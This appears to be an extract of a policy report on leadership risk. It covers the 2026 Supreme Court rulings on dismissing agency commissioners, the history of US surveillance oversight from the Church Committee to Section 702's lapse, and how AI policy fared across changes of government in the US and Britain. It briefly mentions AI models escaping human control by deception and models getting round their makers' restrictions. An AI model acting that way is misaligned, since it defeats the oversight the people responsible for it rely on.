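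Roberts decided only the FTC's case, so the law protecting nuclear regulators formally remains in force. Ari Peskoe of Harvard makes a similar point about energy regulators in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, like the FTC, makes and enforces binding rules, so it is hard to see how its members could win a challenge to their removal. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) assumes that the president can now dismiss them at will. The Court has since declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump removed from the labour relations board, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*.

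### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court held by five votes to four that Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from dismissal without good cause. The governors have 14-year terms. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court held that he had to give her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. She stays in office while the lower courts consider whether he had good cause.

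The majority based the exception on history. Early Congresses chartered two national banks that influenced the currency without being under the president's full control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to those banks. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts on a national "tradition of central banking protected from political interference".

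The two rulings fit together awkwardly. The government had not disputed that the Federal Reserve's protections were constitutional, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may now need a precedent from the founding era to justify their independence. Central banking has such a precedent, but nuclear power and AI do not, although a lawyer could try to argue that the reasons for the Federal Reserve's independence apply to any task where short-term political pressure does lasting harm.

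### The case for each side

Roberts's main argument for presidential control is that voters should know whom to punish if an agency does badly, and they cannot vote against a commissioner. He also argues that agencies free of the president are still subject to politics, since they often become more obedient to Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission's history supports this point, because the joint committee had great influence over it and most Americans had no vote on who chaired that committee. Protected commissioners also don't have to be impartial experts. Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in his concurring opinion that Humphrey owed his post largely to party loyalty and had close ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated.

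Sotomayor answers that continuity and impartial administration matter too, not only accountability to the president. Presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC, because they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could remove members for misconduct. As an example of what independence can do, Jody Freeman, a law professor at Harvard, told Clark and colleagues that federal energy regulators resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal during his first term. She strongly doubts that they would do so again.

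Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave independent agencies wide powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. The president now gains all of those powers. A business that survives one hostile agency may not survive several acting together. Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto and take the powers back.

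The argument from accountability is strongest where voters can see a mistake and a later government can undo it. Most decisions about which AI products may be sold are of this kind, and there is a fair case for letting an elected president direct them. The argument is much weaker where the president might misuse a system in secret or use it to stay in power. Voters may learn of the abuse too late, and a president in his second term will not face them again. An agency offers little protection against such abuse if the president can dismiss its commissioners at will. But independence would also shield commissioners who were wrong, as the Atomic Energy Commission's were about the Detroit reactor.

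### An AI commission under the new law

Congress could still create an AI commission with staggered terms and seats for both parties, but it probably could not protect the members from dismissal if they licensed models or gave orders to developers. A president could then remove every member from the other party soon after taking office, as Trump did at the FTC. This is a serious problem for Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board of technical experts, because its power to reject the training of new models would count as executive power on almost any reading of *Slaughter*.

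An agency that only investigates and reports has a better chance of being independent. The majority left room for bodies that use no executive power, and mentioned work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress. An AI inspectorate that tests government systems and reports to Congress could perhaps have leaders whom the president could not dismiss. It could not stop anything itself, and it would need access to systems controlled by the president's officials.

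Protecting the staff instead of the commissioners might also fail. The president can tell an agency's head to dismiss a subordinate, and can dismiss a head who refuses. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect many federal workers.

Congress has more freedom over procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Senate could also refuse to confirm the president's replacements. A president could still dismiss commissioners, but these measures can stop him from getting a decision out of the agency afterwards. They also make the agency slower, or unable to act at all.

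Whether that paralysis is useful depends on what the law requires when the agency does nothing. Suppose a statute forbids the government to train or deploy a powerful new model without the approval of four of the five commissioners. A president who dismisses the two members from the other party then has only three votes, so to go ahead he would have to persuade the Senate to confirm a replacement, change the statute or openly break it. But if shutting down a dangerous system also takes four votes, he can prevent a shutdown by dismissing two commissioners and leaving their seats empty.

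## United States surveillance powers since the 1970s

Equipment that intercepts foreign spies' messages works just as well on a senator's. American presidents of both parties used it on domestic opponents for decades. In the 1970s Congress set up controls meant to restrain future presidents, and eight have since governed under them.

### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate set up a committee to investigate, chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. In its final report, published in April 1976, the committee found political misuse of intelligence under every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, four Democrats and two Republicans.

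Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Truman received inside information about what journalists planned to publish, and Eisenhower received reports on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice. The Kennedy administration had the FBI tap the phones of a congressional aide and a Washington law firm. Johnson had the FBI check the names of people who worked for Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. Nixon's wiretaps gave the White House political and personal information unrelated to national security.

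The agencies also did a great deal without detailed instructions. The FBI opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and its predecessors obtained copies of millions of private telegrams from three companies over 30 years. The FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

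The one-in-twenty rate used earlier for serious misuse is too low for smaller abuses like these, because six presidents in a row either asked for political intelligence or accepted it. Most of them were sane, and several were widely admired. Church also warned in a 1975 television interview that if a dictator ever took over, the agencies' technology could let him impose total tyranny.

### Controls meant for later presidents

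Until 1978, presidents approved national security wiretaps on their own authority, under rules that a successor could rewrite. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which President Carter signed that October, required a court order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for an official to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorised.

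A secret court hears the applications. The chief justice chooses its members from sitting federal judges for single terms of up to seven years, so a president cannot pick or dismiss them. The court's main weakness is that it usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications. Its defenders reply that the judges often demand changes before ruling, and in 2013 the court reported that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications over three months.

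The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law required the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", the phrase Congress had used for the Atomic Energy Commission. Committee members from the opposing party would therefore know what a president was doing. They could cut off money for an operation but could not easily tell the public about it.

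Inspectors general work inside the departments, where they audit programmes, investigate misconduct and report to Congress. Congress created the first dozen by a general law in 1978 and added one for the Justice Department in 1988 and one for the CIA in 1989. A president may dismiss an inspector general but must tell Congress why. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some. Congress has since required 30 days' notice and, from 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal.

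Only the court could refuse a request in advance. The committees and the inspectors depended on officials telling them what was going on.

### The programme of October 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders when the agency suspected a link to terrorism. The NSA also began collecting metadata in bulk from Americans' phone calls and internet use, showing who contacted whom and when. Bush did not ask Congress to change FISA. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions, which claimed that the president's powers as commander-in-chief overrode FISA.

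The administration avoided all three controls. From January 2002, it told only the surveillance court's presiding judge about the programme, and it did not seek the court's approval. It briefed a few congressional leaders, who could not consult their colleagues or staff. The NSA's inspector general learned of the programme in August 2002, ten months after it began.

Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, and each time someone outside the White House, the attorney general, still had to certify that it was lawful. John Ashcroft signed for more than two years. Then Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office that gives legal advice to the executive, concluded that parts of the programme had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel and chief of staff went to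 Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature. He also refused, and told them that Comey was in charge.

Bush renewed the programme the next day with his counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. He gave way only when Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign in an election year. On 19 March he stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata. Four months later the surveillance court approved the collection under a different law, and the NSA resumed it.

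Justice Department officials had a better legal position than Schlesinger or Milley, since each renewal required the attorney general's certificate. But the requirement came from Bush's own orders, so he could drop it, and for a week he did. He backed down because losing several senior appointees at once would have damaged him politically. The voters who re-elected him that November knew nothing about this. The New York Times had learned of the programme before the election but, at the government's request, held the story until 16 December 2005.

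### Legalisation and the second leak

Bush confirmed the programme the next day and defended it. In January 2007 his administration brought what remained of the warrantless interception under the surveillance court. In July 2008 Congress legalised a similar but broader programme under Section 702 of FISA and gave phone companies immunity for their earlier help, which ended dozens of lawsuits. Barack Obama had promised to support a filibuster against any bill with that immunity, but he voted for this one and kept the programme as president.

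Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the court with rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. The court can approve the certification for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets. The government then orders companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The government had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Messages between Americans and targets also end up in the databases.

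In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was still collecting records of most phone calls made in the United States. This time the surveillance court had approved the collection. Since 2006 it had secretly accepted that a law on business records "relevant" to an investigation could cover the records of nearly every call in the country. In 2009 one of its judges, Reggie Walton, found that ever since the orders began, the NSA had been breaking the court's rules for using the records. He imposed tighter restrictions for some months, but the public did not learn of his findings until after the leak.

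The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in January 2014. Its majority concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress passed a law ending it in June. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order naming a specific person, number or account to get them. The law also let outside lawyers argue before the surveillance court in important cases and required the government to publish the court's major rulings, at least in summary. The NSA ended this narrower phone programme in 2019. No president has publicly revived the bulk collection.

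### Searching for Americans

The FBI can search its share of the Section 702 data for a particular American without a warrant. Officials argue that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, so searching them requires no new permission. Critics think the search matters more than the collection, because that is when an agent chooses an American by name.

In an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, the surveillance court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches and called the violations "persistent and widespread". *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports that agents had searched for crime victims, journalists, members of Congress, Black Lives Matter protesters and people involved in the attack on the Capitol. One batch of searches covered 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign.

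The FBI now makes far fewer searches.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

More than half of the 2021 searches came from one effort to find potential victims of foreign hackers, so measuring from that year exaggerates the fall. The count includes each name, phone number or address only once, however often agents search for it. It also includes every term in a batch if at least one belongs to an American.

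Most of the decline came before Congress acted. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and then required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 wrote such procedures into law and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. According to a fact sheet from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, the Act contains more than 50 reforms. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

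Searches rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase. The FBI did not explain the rise in its letter to Congress, The Record reports. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6 per cent of searches in the year to April 2025 followed the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. At that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 searches would have broken the rules.

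These figures cover only what the FBI records as a search. In a ruling of 17 March 2026, which the government has not published, the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow a large set of results to one American's messages. Analysts who used the filters had skipped the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that auditors could not review searches nobody had logged. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the programme, told Congress in January that the true number of searches might be much higher. The published figures are good evidence that agents make fewer ordinary searches, but they do not measure how often anyone reads an American's messages.

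### The dismissals of 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House asked the oversight board's three Democratic members to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they refused. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. According to MeriTalk, the third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had only days left in her term and did not sue. The dismissals left the board with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum.

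The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had lost its independence once before. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the president's office, and one member resigned in 2007 because the White House had heavily edited the board's first report. Congress then moved the board out of that office and deleted a clause that let the president dismiss members at will, but it did not add one forbidding him to do so.

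LeBlanc and Felten won their case in May 2025 before Judge Reggie Walton, who had found the NSA's violations in 2009. In July the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*, the case on the president's removal power (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told the appeals judges in November 2026 that the 2007 changes showed Congress wanted the board to be independent.

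The case is a good test of whether *Slaughter* allows Congress to protect a watchdog's members from removal, since the board mainly investigates and advises. But the judges could rule for the president without deciding that question, by finding that Congress never clearly protected the board's members.

In September 2025 the depleted board published a review that found intelligence agencies had brought their policies into line with President Biden's 2022 order on privacy. ODNI cites the review in its account of the safeguards. The finding may be right, but the board had no members chosen by the opposition party to check it.

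On 24 January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without the 30 days' notice or detailed reasons required by law. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule therefore gave them little protection, even when a court applied it.

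The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, and in October 2025 the office published a critical review of FBI searches. The review found that the FBI's internal auditing office was short of staff and that the bureau was folding it into another division. The inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

### Congress lets Section 702 expire

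Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, which helped its opponents. The power would end unless majorities in both houses voted to renew it and the president signed the bill, so opponents did not need enough votes to override a veto.

Trump's position has changed more than once. In January 2018 he said that the programme had "unquestionably saved American lives" (House Intelligence Committee, 2023). As a candidate in 2024 he called for major reform. In April 2026 he urged Republicans to renew the programme for 18 months without changes, according to *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026). Republicans worried about privacy helped to defeat that plan and a five-year version. Two short extensions followed.

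On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. Agents would need approval from FBI lawyers, but not a warrant, to search for information about Americans, and deliberate misuse could be punished with five years in prison. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the speaker added a ban on a government digital currency to win over his own party. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

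On 11 June, the House rejected a three-week extension of Section 702, the last attempt before the deadline, by 218 votes to 198, and the power expired the next day. Democrats had refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. Locke Step writes in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. The power therefore lapsed mainly because Democrats objected to who would be using it for the next few weeks.

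Section 702's expiry has had little practical effect so far. The law lets existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and the March 2026 order lasts until March 2027. Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte in July, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wants a quick renewal because companies might stop complying.

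With Pulte gone, Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, want to renew Section 702 before their party takes control of Congress in January. Himes expects the next Congress to pass a "very different" law. Privacy advocates accuse the two men of ignoring the voters, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Trump now says he will oppose renewal unless it comes with his elections bill. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to add Section 702 to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

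More than two dozen civil liberties groups object to that plan. In a letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, they argue that "constitutional protections should not depend on who is president". They want a warrant requirement, partly because AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data in bulk.

Members of Congress are also deciding without the court's latest findings. The law required the government to publish the March ruling, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September. It had done neither by late October, when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing against the ruling.

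### Did the controls fail?

The case that legal limits on surveillance failed rests mainly on 2001. Congress had written FISA to stop presidents from wiretapping in secret on their own authority, but a president did so in the first great emergency after it passed. Officials had followed the Act for 23 years, when obeying it required little sacrifice. Nobody went to prison for breaking it. Victims could rarely sue because they could not prove that anyone had listened to them, and the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 for that reason in 2013.

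The opposing case is that the controls made abuse easier to find and to correct. The record on finding it is mixed.

| Practice | Time until official confirmation | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Copying telegrams | 30 years | Congressional inquiry |
| Warrantless interception | 4 years | Leak to a newspaper |
| Bulk phone records | nearly 12 years | Leak to newspapers |
| Improper FBI searches | about 3 years | Audits and a court opinion |

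The controls themselves exposed only the FBI's searches, but they probably contributed to the leaks. Comey and Goldsmith could judge the programme against FISA, and so could the people who spoke to reporters. Without FISA, the programme reported in December 2005 would have been secret but not apparently illegal.

Congress also corrected the problem only partially. It ended the bulk collection of phone records, and that reform has lasted through three presidencies, but it dealt with the warrantless interception largely by changing the law to permit it. One can defend that change as democratic, since elected members debated the power openly and put a court in charge of the rules. But a later president could also conclude that breaking the law first and asking Congress afterwards may succeed.

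Controls on surveillance have worked much better on officials than on presidents. FBI agents changed their behaviour because auditors read their searches, judges demanded explanations and managers could punish them. But President George W. Bush could decide which judges, members of Congress and inspectors heard about his surveillance programme. American nuclear controls also restrain officials much better than they restrain presidents.

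Good records also matter. Locke Step compares the FBI's searches with its wiretap of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The wiretap needed a judge's approval, but the applications still contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step argues that the inspector general could find the errors only because agents had to set out their reasons under oath, while an ordinary search leaves just a log entry. This is a good argument for requiring warrants even if judges approve nearly all of them, although some people conclude from the errors that warrants are useless. The argument depends on an inspector being free to read the applications and publish their errors.

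In June 2026 Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap left by the expiry of Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress has not renewed the law when the court's order runs out in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. An executive order that tried to avoid that requirement would revive Bush's claim of 2001, but this time courts and voters would know about it.

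## AI policy after changes of government in the United States and Britain

Most American AI policy rests on executive orders and similar presidential documents. President Trump revoked the most important of them, Biden's Executive Order 14110, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. In Britain, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government six months earlier, and it kept the AI institute they had founded.

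### What Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. According to the law firm Covington (2023), its reporting duties for developers rested on the Defense Production Act. Covington expected most AI systems to fall outside these duties, which covered only "dual-use foundation models". The text of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control by deception.

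The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters and companies that rent computing power to foreigners. But most of it assigned tasks to government departments, such as writing guidelines for testing models. By July 2024 they had completed every task due within 270 days, according to the White House (2024). Biden excluded independent regulatory agencies from the order's definition of an agency, as presidents usually did before the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*.

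The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so the repeal was expected. Trump revoked it in section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, as the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. It was 59th in a list of 78 Biden actions. Trump did not have to give notice, hold a hearing or offer a replacement. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

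### What outlasted the order

The revocation ended ongoing duties but could not undo finished work. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, published guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. Companies can still follow it. The reporting duty, however, disappeared. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. A final regulation would probably have lasted some months longer, because withdrawing one normally takes a formal process.

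Rules on how civilian agencies use AI survived in altered form. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's version with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the agencies' chief AI officers, their lists of AI uses and a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits. The rules survived partly because Congress had passed a 2020 law requiring the budget office to issue such guidance and a 2022 law requiring the lists. The lists began with an order Trump himself signed in December 2020.

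Trump kept some of Biden's policies. In June 2025, he amended Biden's last cybersecurity order but left much of it in force (Federal Register, 2025).

The most important part of Biden's AI policy for leadership risk is National Security Memorandum 25, which limited the government's own use of AI. Biden issued it in October 2024 to carry out section 4.8 of his executive order on AI, according to the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A framework published with it prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing human beings from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump left the memorandum in place when he revoked the order in January 2025, and it outlasted the order by more than 16 months.

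On 5 June 2026 he rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, says the new memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, is more favourable and counts its ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance among several new restraints. EPIC's view is more convincing, because unlawful surveillance was already unlawful and the new memorandum creates no right enforceable in court. Almost every such document, including Biden's, has the same clause. The new memorandum also calls for the rules for security agencies to match M-25-21 where appropriate, so M-25-21, which descends from Biden's civilian rules, may still shape them.

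In December 2024, Congress included in a defence law a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot rescind that statement by memorandum. A president could perhaps ignore it, since a statement of policy is hard to enforce, but would have to explain that decision to Congress.

### The same president changes course

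Three days before the new memorandum, Trump signed an order that returned to one of Biden's concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Order 14110. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

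Biden's order made reporting compulsory and covered weapons and deception as well as hacking, while Trump's order is voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a stronger, fuller draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns.

Klare attributes the change of direction to models that got round their makers' restrictions, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, none of which involved an election. American policy went from compulsory reporting to almost nothing when the presidency changed hands, and then part of the way back under the same president in 17 months. Controls on AI therefore have to remain in place when the leader who introduced them changes their mind, as well as when that leader leaves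 office.

### The American institute

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop standards for them. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Executive Order 14110 had not created the institute by name, so revoking the order did not close it.

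The institute's director left in February 2025. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its work changed less than this suggests. The centre remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and went on studying cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also took on assessing foreign models, especially Chinese ones, and defending American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

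The centre's position became much less certain in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected the centre to play "a meaningful role" in reviews under the June order because it had so much of the government's expertise. But the order gives the central decision to the National Security Agency. It does not name the centre, and it requires officials only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. Officials then suspended the centre's similar work, as noted earlier.

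### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. That November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers. He kept its chairman, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom Sunak's government had appointed.

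In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and he created a team to work with the Home Office on research into criminal uses of AI. The institute's main research on dangerous abilities and safeguards continued. According to 2025 figures, it has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it far larger than the American institute was under Biden.

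The British institute has as little legal power as its American counterpart. It tests models with the companies' consent and cannot demand access, delay a release or impose a fine. Labour has not introduced the law it promised. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament.

Labour reversed other Conservative plans for AI. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer after all. The institute, which had staff and a current budget, survived the handover better than these promises of future spending, although Labour also liked the institute more.

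### Why the American body changed more

One explanation for the difference is the attitude of the incoming party. Republicans associated the American institute with an order they had promised to repeal, while Labour wanted to strengthen the British one. The other obvious explanations are money and personnel. A large organisation with its own researchers is harder to redirect than a small one, and British civil servants mostly stay in their jobs when the government changes, whereas a new American president fills about 4,000 posts. Legal protection cannot explain the difference, because neither institute had a founding statute.

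The dates suggest that Kyle may have renamed the British institute more because of the new government in Washington than the one in London. He renamed it seven months after Labour took office but only 25 days after Trump did. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. The British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other.

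Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The countries differed in party attitudes, money, personnel and constitution, so any one of the four, or none of them, could account for the result. It is also unclear how to measure which body changed more. The American one clearly changed more in name and rhetoric, but both kept testing models for similar dangers in 2025. The American centre's biggest loss came in 2026, long after the handover.

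The British institute's record is weak evidence about leadership risk, because the institute has faced only one new government, which approved of it, and has not yet faced a hostile one. A government that wanted to close it would probably succeed, since a minister's decision would be enough. Even a statute would offer less protection than one would in the United States, because a British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal laws it dislikes.

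### How long executive orders last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower studied American executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order when they were ideologically further from the president who had signed it. Her data end before Trump's first term, so they do not include the large batches of orders that he and Biden each revoked at the start of their presidencies.

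William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents gain so much by acting alone because Congress and the courts seldom overturn what they do. Whether an executive order survives therefore depends mainly on the next president. Orders suit a president who wants to act quickly, but this dependence is a serious weakness in a control meant to bind his successors.

Some orders last for decades, but they are not secure. President Johnson's 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors survived ten later presidents, including Trump in his first term, but Trump revoked it on the second day of his second term. Reagan's 1981 order on intelligence activities is still in force, with amendments, largely because every later president has found it useful. By contrast, presidents have revoked or reinstated the ban on American aid to foreign groups that provide or promote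 abortion at each of the six changes of party in the White House since 1993.

AI safety policy could follow either pattern. Technical guidance has so far lasted, like Reagan's order, while compulsory reporting was dropped after a change of party, like the abortion rule. Thrower's result suggests that the outcome depends on whether the parties come to disagree ideologically about AI, which an order's wording can do little to change.

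### What a statute adds

To repeal an American statute, its opponents need majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. This takes much longer than a president's signature alone, but it does happen. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it.

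The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, which Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons before Congress overrode him. The Act has since survived two changes of party in the White House, and the House Science Committee (2026) still described it as directing federal agencies. But it mostly coordinates research and does not restrain anybody powerful, so nobody has had much reason to attack it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a law that did restrain powerful people would last as long.

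A statute can also preserve a body without making it independent. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of an annual U.S. defence law, required the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. A later secretary cannot lawfully abolish the committee, but its members include the deputy secretary and the vice chiefs of the armed services, all of whom a president can replace.

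An advantage of using executive orders for AI is that a government can correct them quickly. A law passed in 2023 might have fixed the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for years, even if smaller models became just as dangerous. Congress could avoid this by writing the reporting duty into a statute and letting officials set the threshold, but it would then have to trust them not to set it so high that the duty applied to nobody.

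### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary.

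Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls on its models' behaviour.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
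- By the same date it "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The weakest wording applies to the committee, which is supposed to notice if a company breaks its promises. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, but the law requires financial audits and punishes false ones. The accord's dates are only promises, so a company that misses one breaks no law.

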